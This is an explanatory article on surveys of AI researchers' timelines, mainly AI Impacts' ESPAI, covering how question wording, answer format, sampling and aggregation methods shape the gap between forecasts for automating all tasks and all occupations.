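# Question framing and group differences in surveys of AI researchers' timelines

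## What the surveys ask and who answers

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do all the work that people do. There is no established method for making such forecasts well, so a common substitute is to ask the people who work on AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016 with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for authors at leading AI venues. The paper on the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), ranked 16th among the world's "most discussed" papers of its year, according to AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ*.

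*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 edition of the survey. Some answered a question about when machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others answered a question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap does not come from a difference between two kinds of researcher. The two events seem similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task would seem able to fill every occupation. If the dates had come from separate polls of academics and engineers, many readers would have attributed the gap to a deep disagreement between the two groups.

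AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance that automating "all tasks or occupations" becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is a fairer summary of what researchers expect, but it doesn't show how much of its width comes from uncertainty about AI and how much from the wording of the questions.

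### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The survey says that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task better and at lower cost than human workers. The other event, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than human workers. Both bars are high, because a single task or occupation at which people remained better or cheaper would delay the event. If anything, the FAOL wording is more lenient, since it requires only that the machines could be built.

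Both definitions come with the same two instructions. Respondents should ignore aspects of work in which being human is itself an advantage (the example is acceptance as a jury member), and they should "Think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could do everything a surgeon does therefore counts, even if every hospital still employs surgeons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, contradicts the second instruction by describing FAOL as an event that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have misread FAOL in the same way, and Grace and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the late FAOL date.

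Only the HLMI question includes the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before respondents reach the FAOL question about all occupations, they estimate when machines could take over four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Comparing HLMI with FAOL therefore means comparing two blocks of questions that differ in several ways besides the words "task" and "occupation".

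A separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues used an even looser event, human-level machine intelligence, which arrives when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The name is similar to HLMI, so readers may mistake the dates given for the two events as answers to the same question. The 2019 definition allows machines to fall short on almost a tenth of the tasks, compares them with the median paid worker, and sets no condition on cost. Any world with HLMI would also meet the 2019 definition, but not the reverse, so a consistent forecaster must date the 2019 event no later than HLMI.

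### Two ways of giving the answer

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, enter the number of years until the event becomes that likely. In the fixed-years format, they see three dates and enter the probability that the event will have happened by each. The table shows the HLMI question in both formats, based on AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), with answers from an imaginary respondent who thinks the chance of still being without HLMI halves every 20 years.

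| Fixed-probabilities screen | Answer | Fixed-years screen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 3 | Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 29% |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 50% |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 66 | Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 75% |

All six answers are points on one curve, and a person with settled, consistent beliefs would reveal the same curve in either format. But in every edition for which AI Impacts has reported the comparison, respondents give later dates in the fixed-years format. Their numbers also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version of the FAOL question were 50, 100 and 200 years.

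The fixed-years version of the HLMI question stops at 40 years, whereas the versions for occupations and narrower tasks run to 50. Grace and colleagues explain that the discrepancy entered an earlier edition by mistake and that they kept it for continuity. The fixed-probabilities version lets respondents type any number. Some entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, and the analysts converted it. Some typed "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. In the fixed-years version, the closest a respondent can come to answering "never" is to give a low probability at every date, which does not show what they expect after the last one.

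The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities to estimate the chance of the event by any year. They then average all respondents' curves, weighting the two formats equally. This average is the aggregate forecast, and the 50% year is the year in which it crosses 50%. Both 2047 and 2116 are 50% years calculated this way, not dates that a typical researcher entered.

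### Who received the questionnaire

AI Impacts sent the first two editions to authors at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The figures for December 2024 come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which covered that edition when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents for the two earliest editions.

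| ESPAI edition | Population invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Above 15% |
| 2022 | A random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Above 11% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues; 20,066 addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues; 19,874 addresses | 2,052, of whom 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% |

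The rates for 2016 and 2022 are lower bounds. AI Impacts reports that the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. The 2022 bound is based on Grace and colleagues, who say they invited more than three times as many people in 2023 as in 2022. The 2023 and 2024 rates have different denominators. The 15% for 2023 excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced; with all addresses included, the rate was about 14%, compared with 10% in 2024. The analysts also removed 472 of the 2024 respondents, nearly a quarter, because they had been invited by mistake.

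A response rate of 10% or 15% is ordinary for a list of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The response rate matters less than whether those who answered think differently from those who did not. To limit such differences in 2023, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and it offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate. It also looked up the characteristics of many people who had not replied. It found that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, people with a first degree from Asia at 84%, and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69%.

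The difference for Asia is the most relevant to timelines, because respondents who studied there expected HLMI sooner than the rest. Their lower participation therefore makes the published date, if anything, a little too late. The gap in participation is modest, so the effect on the aggregate is probably small.

People who were never invited are a harder problem, because the survey covers only authors at certain venues, a narrower group than AI experts or the AI industry. Portfolio reports, citing the study, that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This affects any comparison between "AI researchers" and "people at the leading laboratories". The newest figures are also dated, since the answers from December 2024 were about 21 months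 old at publication.

The growth from two venues to six could in principle have changed the forecast dates between 2022 and 2023 by itself. To check, Grace and colleagues separated out the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample where they compared the two.

### Random assignment and group membership

In 2023 the survey software randomly assigned each respondent, with equal probability, to the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities format for the whole survey. A separate random draw determined whether the respondent received the HLMI question (1,714 usable answers) or the FAOL block (774). Because assignment was random, each group should contain about the same mix of countries, ages, employers and opinions. A difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance is therefore an effect of the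 questions, just as in a randomized drug trial such a difference is an effect of the drug.

Random assignment can still fail if different questions cause different numbers of people to drop out, but few people dropped out here. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts notes that the most-skipped question, which 90% answered, asked for the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers. That question is in the block leading up to FAOL, so some selection there is possible, but a loss of this size could hardly account for a gap of 69 years between two central estimates. The low response rate is less of a problem for the framing gap than for the dates themselves. People who ignored the invitation might have reacted less strongly to the wording, but that would not change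 the effect on those who answered.

Differences between respondents by region, career or employer are correlations, because nobody assigned respondents to these groups. When researchers with a first degree from Asia give earlier dates than others, where they studied may have shaped their beliefs, or they may be younger, work in different branches of AI or have different employers. The people who chose to reply may also differ from their colleagues in ways that vary by group. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which of these explanations are right.

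The effect of question format largely cancels out when comparing groups within one survey. Suppose researchers in two regions hold identical beliefs, the fixed-years format adds ten years to the date a person would otherwise give, and half the researchers in each region receive that format. The average date rises by five years in both regions, so the difference between them stays at zero. An artificial gap can still appear if chance splits a small group unevenly between formats, or if one region reacts more strongly to the format than the other. An analyst can test for both by comparing the regions within each format separately.

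If the two regions answered different surveys, one in each format, their identical beliefs would produce a ten-year gap that came entirely from the questionnaire, and a larger sample would not reveal the error. Surveys can also produce a false gap if they define the event differently, as with HLMI in one and the looser 2019 definition in another, or if they state different conditions or combine answers differently. The survey date matters too. The 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which were fourteen months apart and used nearly identical questions. Two questions count as matched only if they agree on event, conditions, answer format, survey date and method of aggregation. Most published comparisons between AI researchers and other forecasters use surveys that different teams designed for different purposes. In those cases, a gap of a decade or two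 is weak evidence of disagreement until someone has worked out how much of it the questions alone could produce.

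## How to put framing gaps and group gaps on one scale

Comparing a framing gap with a group gap requires expressing both in the same unit. The usual unit is the 50% year, but analysts' choices in fitting and combining respondents' curves can shift it by years. Two curves can also seem close together or far apart, depending on how one measures the distance between them.

### From three answers to a curve

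Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a number of years from the survey (t₁, t₂, t₃) with the probability that the event has happened by then (p₁, p₂, p₃). Both answer formats yield such points, so the same calculation works for both. Grace and colleagues discard an answer if its probabilities fall over time, since an event that has happened by one date has also happened by any later date. In 2023, 196 respondents made this mistake at least once.

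The analysts then look for a gamma distribution that passes as close as possible to the three points. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) · θ^k)] · ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ) dx

where F(t) is the chance that the event happens within t years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The scale θ stretches the curve in time, so doubling θ doubles every waiting time. The shape k determines how the yearly chance develops. If k is 1, the event is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived yet. If k is larger, the yearly chance starts near zero and grows. For each respondent, the software searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors:

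[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

With k = 1, the curve simplifies to F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. The imaginary respondent who thinks the chance of still not having HLMI halves every 20 years has this curve with m = 20, so the fit is perfect.

Real answers often fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally match two points but not three. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024, found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passes through two of the points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%.

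The cause is the squared error, which counts a miss of ten percentage points near 90% no more heavily than a miss of ten points near 50%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, −[p · log F(t) + (1 − p) · log(1 − F(t))], added up over the three points. This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty at a point where the respondent was less than certain. He also tried other standard families of curves, as well as some of his own design that always pass through all three points. (The method behind these is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.)

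None of these changes moved the aggregate forecast much, and Adamczewski writes that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. This is probably partly because most of the fits were decent and the bad ones went wrong at the ends, leaving the 50% point close to where the respondent put it. The choice of curve is therefore unlikely to cause a gap between two groups' 50% years. It matters more for claims about individual respondents' tails, such as how many leave a 10% chance that HLMI is more than a century away.

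Analysts could compare the raw answers to a single question in a single format without using curves. They need curves to combine the two formats or to compare editions. Editions need them because "20 years from now" referred to 2042 in one edition and to 2043 in the next.

### From many curves to one date

The aggregate forecast is the mean of all n respondents' curves at each date:

G(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

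The 50% year is when G(t) reaches one half. This method averages probabilities at a given date, which is very different from averaging the dates at which people reach a given probability.

Suppose that only two people answer, both with k = 1. Anna's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and Ben's after 100. The mean of their waiting times is 55 years. The mean of their curves reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1

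which happens at t ≈ 26. By then Anna's curve stands at about 84% and Ben's at about 16%. The average comes out much closer to Anna's date than to Ben's because her curve climbs quickly and soon contributes nearly all it can, whereas Ben's has hardly started to climb.

If Ben now moves his date from 100 to 1,000 years, the mean waiting time jumps from 55 to 505 years, while the year count at which the averaged curve reaches 50% rises only from 26 to 49. The main argument for averaging probabilities is that extreme answers affect the result less. In the fixed-probabilities format of the FAOL question, the mean of the answers for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. Since the analysts record "never" as 100 million years, about three such answers among fewer than 400 would be enough to produce that mean. Grace and colleagues report that their aggregate did not depend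 on the value they chose for "never". Whether a curve stays at zero for a million years or 100 million, it adds zero to the average in 2100.

The averaged curve is also flatter than Anna's or Ben's. In each of their forecasts, the wait for a 90% chance is 22 times as long as the wait for a 10% chance. In the average, it is about 81 times as long (232 years against just under 3). The average is wider because it combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between them. A wide aggregate forecast could therefore come from confident people with conflicting views or from people who share the same doubts.

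### Other ways of combining the curves

Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves, which at any given date is the height that half of the respondents' curves exceed. If we add a third person, Clara, whose curve reaches 50% after 20 years, the median curve is Clara's, because the three curves never cross.

| Chance of the event | Years until the mean curve reaches it | Years until the median curve reaches it |
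|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 23 | 20 |
| 90% | 175 | 66 |

The median is slightly later than the mean at low probabilities and much earlier at high ones. Adamczewski found the same crossover in the real answers to every question he plotted, and it was strongest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability, while a minority with high probabilities pulls up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into one cluster near zero and another near certainty. Most respondents consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a minority who still doubt it keep the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers are less lopsided and do not split this way.

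Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it partly because, he says, the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same result, though he had no proof and asked readers for one. The claim fails with two respondents, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. For Anna and Ben, the median of the years is 55, while the median of the probabilities gives 26. The claim does hold for an odd number of steadily rising curves, because more than half of the curves have reached 50% by a given date exactly when more than half of the 50% years fall by that date. With hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are normally so close that having an even number makes no practical difference.

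His pooled estimate gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight and uses the median and his own curves. The range that AI Impacts recommends quoting, 2048 to 2103, comes from this estimate. The table shows the pooled estimate beside his recalculation of the two separate forecasts with the older method, which uses gamma curves and the mean.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
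| HLMI, older method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, older method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years before HLMI does by the older method, although half its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers. This happens because Adamczewski pooled the answers with the median. With the mean, the curve would have reached only 65% in 2110, halfway between 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. It would also have passed 35% by 2051, only three years after the median reached 20%. The choice makes less difference in the middle of the curve. Anyone comparing the years when two surveys reach 20% or 80% therefore has to check how each team combined its answers, even if the questions were identical.

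He pooled the two events because readers tend to quote only one of them. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL dates. Pooling makes selective quotation harder but hides the framing gap. It is safe for group comparisons only when each group has the same mix of questions.

There is also a case for averaging odds instead of probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Their mean is 5.5%. If the second person had said 0.1%, the mean would fall only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. With these data, however, a single respondent who answers 0% or 100% determines the whole geometric mean. Adamczewski experimented with caps on extreme answers and found that the ordinary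 mean behaves roughly as if nobody had been allowed to go below 10% or above 90%. He considers that a severe restriction for a survey that asks people when they would be 10% and 90% sure. But if extreme answers mostly reflect overconfidence, ignoring them may be right.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used another method for their 2019 survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, then drew one curve from the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters. They had registered a plan to use the mean of the probabilities but switched to this method, citing evidence that it leads to more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. They also ran the planned analysis, and compared with it, the new method produced a steeper aggregate curve but almost the same 50% year. They think the steepness is partly due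 to the gamma curve, which assumes that the event is certain to happen eventually.

The two medians can come from different people, so the resulting curve may not resemble anyone's opinion. Suppose three respondents have curves with shapes 1, 2 and 10 and scales 10, 100 and 20. Their curves reach 50% after about 7, 168 and 193 years. A curve with the median shape, 2, and the median scale, 20, reaches 50% after 34 years, even though two of the three people expect to wait more than 160. The 2019 data showed no distortion this large, but the risk would be greater in a small subgroup.

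A small difference in method can reverse the direction of a small gap. The published 50% year for HLMI from the 2016 survey is 2061, but Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers with their own method and got 2058. Their 50% year for human-level machine intelligence in the 2019 survey was 2060. The published figures therefore suggest that the expected date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2019, but with the method held constant it moved two years later. That difference was not statistically significant, and the 2019 event was also easier to reach. Smaller changes can also shift a date, as when Grace and colleagues first reported the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059 and later as 2060, after minor changes to their code and data cleaning.

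### Three measures of a gap

Once the curves are comparable, one can measure the gap between them in at least three ways: subtract the dates at which they reach the same probability, divide the waiting times to those dates, or pick one date and subtract the probabilities. For HLMI and FAOL in 2023, the first two methods give the following results, with waiting times counted from 2023. The 10% and 50% years come from Grace and colleagues, and the 20% and 80% years from Adamczewski's recalculation.

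| Chance of the event | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 | 9.4 |

So the same answers support a gap of 10 years or of 733. The familiar figure of 69 years is correct, but it describes one point on two curves that move further apart the higher one goes. (At 50%, Adamczewski's recalculation puts FAOL in 2110, not 2116, which makes the gap 63 years and the ratio 3.6.)

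The ratio is much steadier. Up to the 50% level, FAOL takes between three and a half and four times as long as HLMI, so its curve is roughly the HLMI curve stretched in time. This pattern breaks down at 80%, because a mean of probabilities cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents have curves close to zero. The 80% year for FAOL therefore depends mostly on how long the most doubtful respondents' curves stay near zero, and is a poor guide to what the others think.

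The probability gap between the two forecasts rises and then falls. In 2031 the HLMI curve is at 20% and the FAOL curve is below 10%, so they are less than 20 points apart. The gap is a little over 30 points in 2051 and 30 points in 2110 (80% against 50%). By 2843, when the gap in years is largest, FAOL has reached 80% and HLMI cannot exceed 100%, so the curves are at most 20 points apart.

Years are the natural measure for questions about preparation time. A government that wants to know how much more time it would have to retrain workers if one forecast were right instead of the other needs an answer in years. But a gap in years needs a stated probability, and a cautious planner may care more about the year a forecast reaches 10% than the year it reaches 50%. At 10%, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts are a decade apart.

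A difference in probability suits decisions tied to a date. The owners of a power station due to close in 2050 need to know how likely HLMI is by then, and it makes no difference to them whether a sceptical group's 50% year is 2150 or 2400. This measure also works when respondents answer "never", whereas a group in which most people say "never" may have no 50% year. It needs no fitted curves if both groups answered in the fixed-years format. For example, the mean raw answers for 20 years ahead were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, a gap of 22 points. However, the difference between any two forecasts is small at a date so early that both are near zero, or so late that both are near 100%.

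The ratio is usually the best measure for judging whether a change of wording matters more than a respondent's region or profession, because answers about waiting times seem to differ more by multiples than by fixed numbers of years. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the 15th percentile of their answers was 20 years, the median 70 and the 85th percentile 200. The 85th percentile is 130 years above the median and the 15th is only 50 below it, but the ratios are similar, since the 85th percentile is 2.9 times the median and the median is 3.5 times the 15th percentile.

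Zhang and colleagues estimated a framing gap and a group gap on this scale with one regression. It modeled the logarithm of the waiting time until a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, using 289 respondents to the 2019 survey. A coefficient of b means that the characteristic multiplies the waiting time by e^b. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570, so people who answered in that format gave waiting times 57% as long (e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57) as those who answered in the fixed-years format. The coefficient for having a first degree from Asia instead of North America was −0.495, which makes waiting times 61% as long.

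These gaps correspond to forecasts about 43% and 39% shorter, so the answer format and the region of study shifted the forecasts by similar amounts. The paper describes them as "57% shorter" and "49% shorter", apparently from reading the coefficients directly as percentages. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to add that none would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

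Ratios are also fairer when the surveys took place years apart. As forecasts move closer to the present, gaps in years tend to shrink even if people disagree as much as ever. A ten-year gap is a small disagreement between groups that expect to wait 50 and 60 years, but a large one between groups that expect to wait 5 and 15 years, because one group expects to wait three times as long as the other.

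The latest edition of ESPAI shows how this can mislead. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the December 2024 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. Counted from 2024, the waiting times are 18 and 74 years, a ratio of 4.1, slightly higher than the 3.9 in 2023. But the gap between the two dates fell from 69 years to 56, which makes the framing effect look weaker. If AI Impacts combined the answers in the same way both times, both forecasts moved closer while the relative effect of the wording stayed about the same.

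The ratio can also mislead, because it rises over time even if the forecast dates stay the same. Suppose one group expects HLMI in 2040 and another in 2060. In 2020 those dates are 20 and 40 years away, a ratio of 2. In 2030 they are 10 and 30 years away, a ratio of 3. If the 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL had stayed at 2047 and 2116, the ratio would still have risen from 3.9 to 4.0 after one year. The rise to 4.1 is therefore no evidence that the wording matters more than it did. For surveys many years apart, it is safest to look at the calendar dates alongside the ratio.

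### Sampling error and spread of opinion

Published charts often show a shaded band around the aggregate forecast. In the main ESPAI charts, the band is a bootstrap interval, which shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same population had answered. Analysts calculate it by drawing a new sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculating the aggregate curve. They repeat this thousands of times (Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions), and the middle 95% of the resulting curves form the band.

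In a large survey this band is narrow however much people disagree. A probability lies between 0% and 100%, so the standard deviation of the answers cannot exceed 50 points, which it would reach if half the respondents said 0% and half said 100%. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, it is at most 1.2 points, so the 95% interval extends at most 2.4 points either side of the mean. For the 774 who answered the FAOL question, the limit is 3.5 points either side, and for the difference between the two means it is about 4 points. Chance in who was selected therefore cannot explain a gap of 30 points.

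An error of a given number of percentage points corresponds to more years where the curve is flatter. The FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, about half a point a year, so an error of 3.5 points there amounts to roughly seven years. The next 30 points take more than seven centuries, so the same error there could amount to decades. This may also be why Adamczewski's recalculation moved the FAOL date by six years and left the HLMI date unchanged.

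Estimates from small groups are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues got 49 people who had taken the 2016 survey to answer the HLMI question again in 2019. Their combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, but this 14-year shift was not statistically significant. With 49 respondents, the sampling error is at most 14 percentage points either side of the mean. A comparison between, say, government researchers and everyone else may rely on groups of about that size.

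The spread of opinion is a different quantity, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, not because researchers agreed more. The number of HLMI answers rose from 461 to 1,714, which by itself would cut the band's width roughly in half. To show the disagreement, Adamczewski shades the area containing the middle half of the individual curves. In his pooled forecast, this area runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He chose the middle half because an area containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

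As Adamczewski acknowledges, some of that width comes from pooling answers to different questions in different formats, rather than from disagreement between people. Measuring how far researchers disagree with each other requires comparing people who saw the same question in the same format. Among those who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the 15th percentile was 7 years and the 85th was 50. This sevenfold difference between researchers who read identical wording is larger than the fourfold difference between the average forecasts for HLMI and FAOL.

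## The gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations

In every edition of ESPAI, respondents who forecast the automation of all occupations gave much later dates than those who forecast the automation of all tasks. The table shows the years by which the forecasts reach 50% probability. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2022 and 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues, and the December 2024 dates from Portfolio.

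| ESPAI edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Waiting times in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 45 and 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 and 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

The FAOL forecast from the 2016 survey varies slightly between publications. The text of the original paper gives a wait of 122 years, its abstract gives 120, and Grace and colleagues give the date as 2136 in the 2025 journal version of their paper. The difference barely affects the ratio.

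Between 2022 and December 2024, the gap fell from 104 years to 56 because both waiting times roughly halved. The ratio of the longer wait to the shorter rose slightly, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that researchers came to see the two events as more alike. The small rise means little, since the ratio goes up as time passes even if the forecast dates stay the same.

The bigger jump in the ratio, from 2.7 to 3.7, came mostly from the FAOL forecast, which moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier. Chance may explain much of this change. Of the 738 respondents in 2022, 461 answered the HLMI question, so at most 277 can have answered the FAOL question if nobody saw both. A group of that size has a sampling error of up to six percentage points in either direction, and the FAOL curve is so flat near its midpoint that a six-point error can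 shift the forecast by more than a decade.

The gap is much too large and too regular to be chance. It also appears within regions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected to wait 30 years for HLMI and 104 for FAOL, while those with a first degree from North America expected to wait 74 and 169. The gap also appears whether researchers gave a number of years or a probability. In the raw 2023 answers that AI Impacts published, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, and the median probability of the event within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

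### Why full automation should not come later

Suppose that every occupation consists entirely of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything that a plumber does, everything that a judge does, and so on through the whole list of jobs. HLMI then implies FAOL. The reverse does not hold, because people also do things that are not part of anyone's job. A consistent forecaster who accepts the premise must therefore give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI at every date:

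P(FAOL by year t) ≥ P(HLMI by year t)

If every respondent's forecasts satisfy this inequality, the average of their curves does too. The aggregate forecast should therefore reach 50% for FAOL no later than for HLMI, but in the survey it reaches 50% for FAOL decades later.

No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one of the two questions. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes a similar reversal between two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event could happen only if the first group's event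 happened too.

Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In their example, the invasion provides a reason for the diplomatic break, which makes the combination seem more likely. The HLMI definition adds no such reason. So the experiment makes it less surprising that experts gave the stricter event an earlier date, but does not explain it.

The survey's designers evidently thought tasks and occupations were closely related. The FAOL definition refers to machines that could "carry out the task", where "the task" is a whole occupation. According to the 2016 paper, the HLMI definition was adapted from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required a machine to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues write that one could naturally think of an occupation as a complex task or as composed of tasks, though they call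 the relationship debatable.

Whether the premise is true depends on how broadly one defines "task". A nurse takes blood pressure, gives injections and writes up notes, but also notices that a quiet patient has become confused, decides whom to see first, and remembers what a family said last week. If all of these are tasks, then occupations reduce to tasks almost by definition. But if a task has to be short and well specified, like an item on a checklist, then machines could do every task and still be unable to do the job.

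Research on automation often uses the narrower sense. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They estimate that if the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time.

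Success rates like these leave a large gap between tasks and jobs. If a week's work consists of 20 tasks that must all go right, and failures are independent, a machine with a 97% chance of succeeding at each task has a 54% chance of getting through the week without a failure, while one with an 88% chance per task has only an 8% chance. People fail at tasks too, so a machine need not reach 100% to replace them. Someone who follows this kind of research could reasonably expect machines to handle most tasks soon and whole jobs much later.

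AI researchers also describe their own work in this way. Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI systems to take over research sub-tasks while people kept the high-level direction, and only later to run complete research cycles by themselves. But HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task. Setting the direction of a research project is surely a task in the broad sense, so a respondent who read the definition literally would expect HLMI to arrive only once machines could do that too.

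Some of the 2023 answers suggest that respondents to the HLMI question did not consider the hardest tasks one by one. The survey also covered 39 specific tasks, including solving long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. The aggregate forecast for that task reached 50% after 27 years, while the forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, reached 50% after 24. These forecasts can be reconciled, since human workers almost never solve such problems and machines might not need to solve them to count as better. The groups answering the two questions also differed. Still, a forecast that puts HLMI three years before one of the tasks it covers is what one would expect if people answered the HLMI question from a general impression of progress.

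### The condition on scientific activity

Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for a world war, a severe pandemic or another event that might stop research, which would make their dates later. This is consistent with the direction of the gap, and we can calculate how much disruption they would have to expect to explain it.

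Let h be the chance of full automation within a given period if nothing disrupts science, d the chance of a disruption, and x the chance of full automation despite a disruption. If respondents treat tasks and occupations as equivalent, then

P(FAOL) = (1 − d) · h + d · x

Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, which can stand in for h, and the mean for FAOL was 6.0%. The assumption most favorable to the explanation is that a disruption rules out full automation, so that x is zero. Even then, d must be about 67%. Under the same assumption, the answers for 20 years ahead (34.7% and 12.3%) require a d of about 65%.

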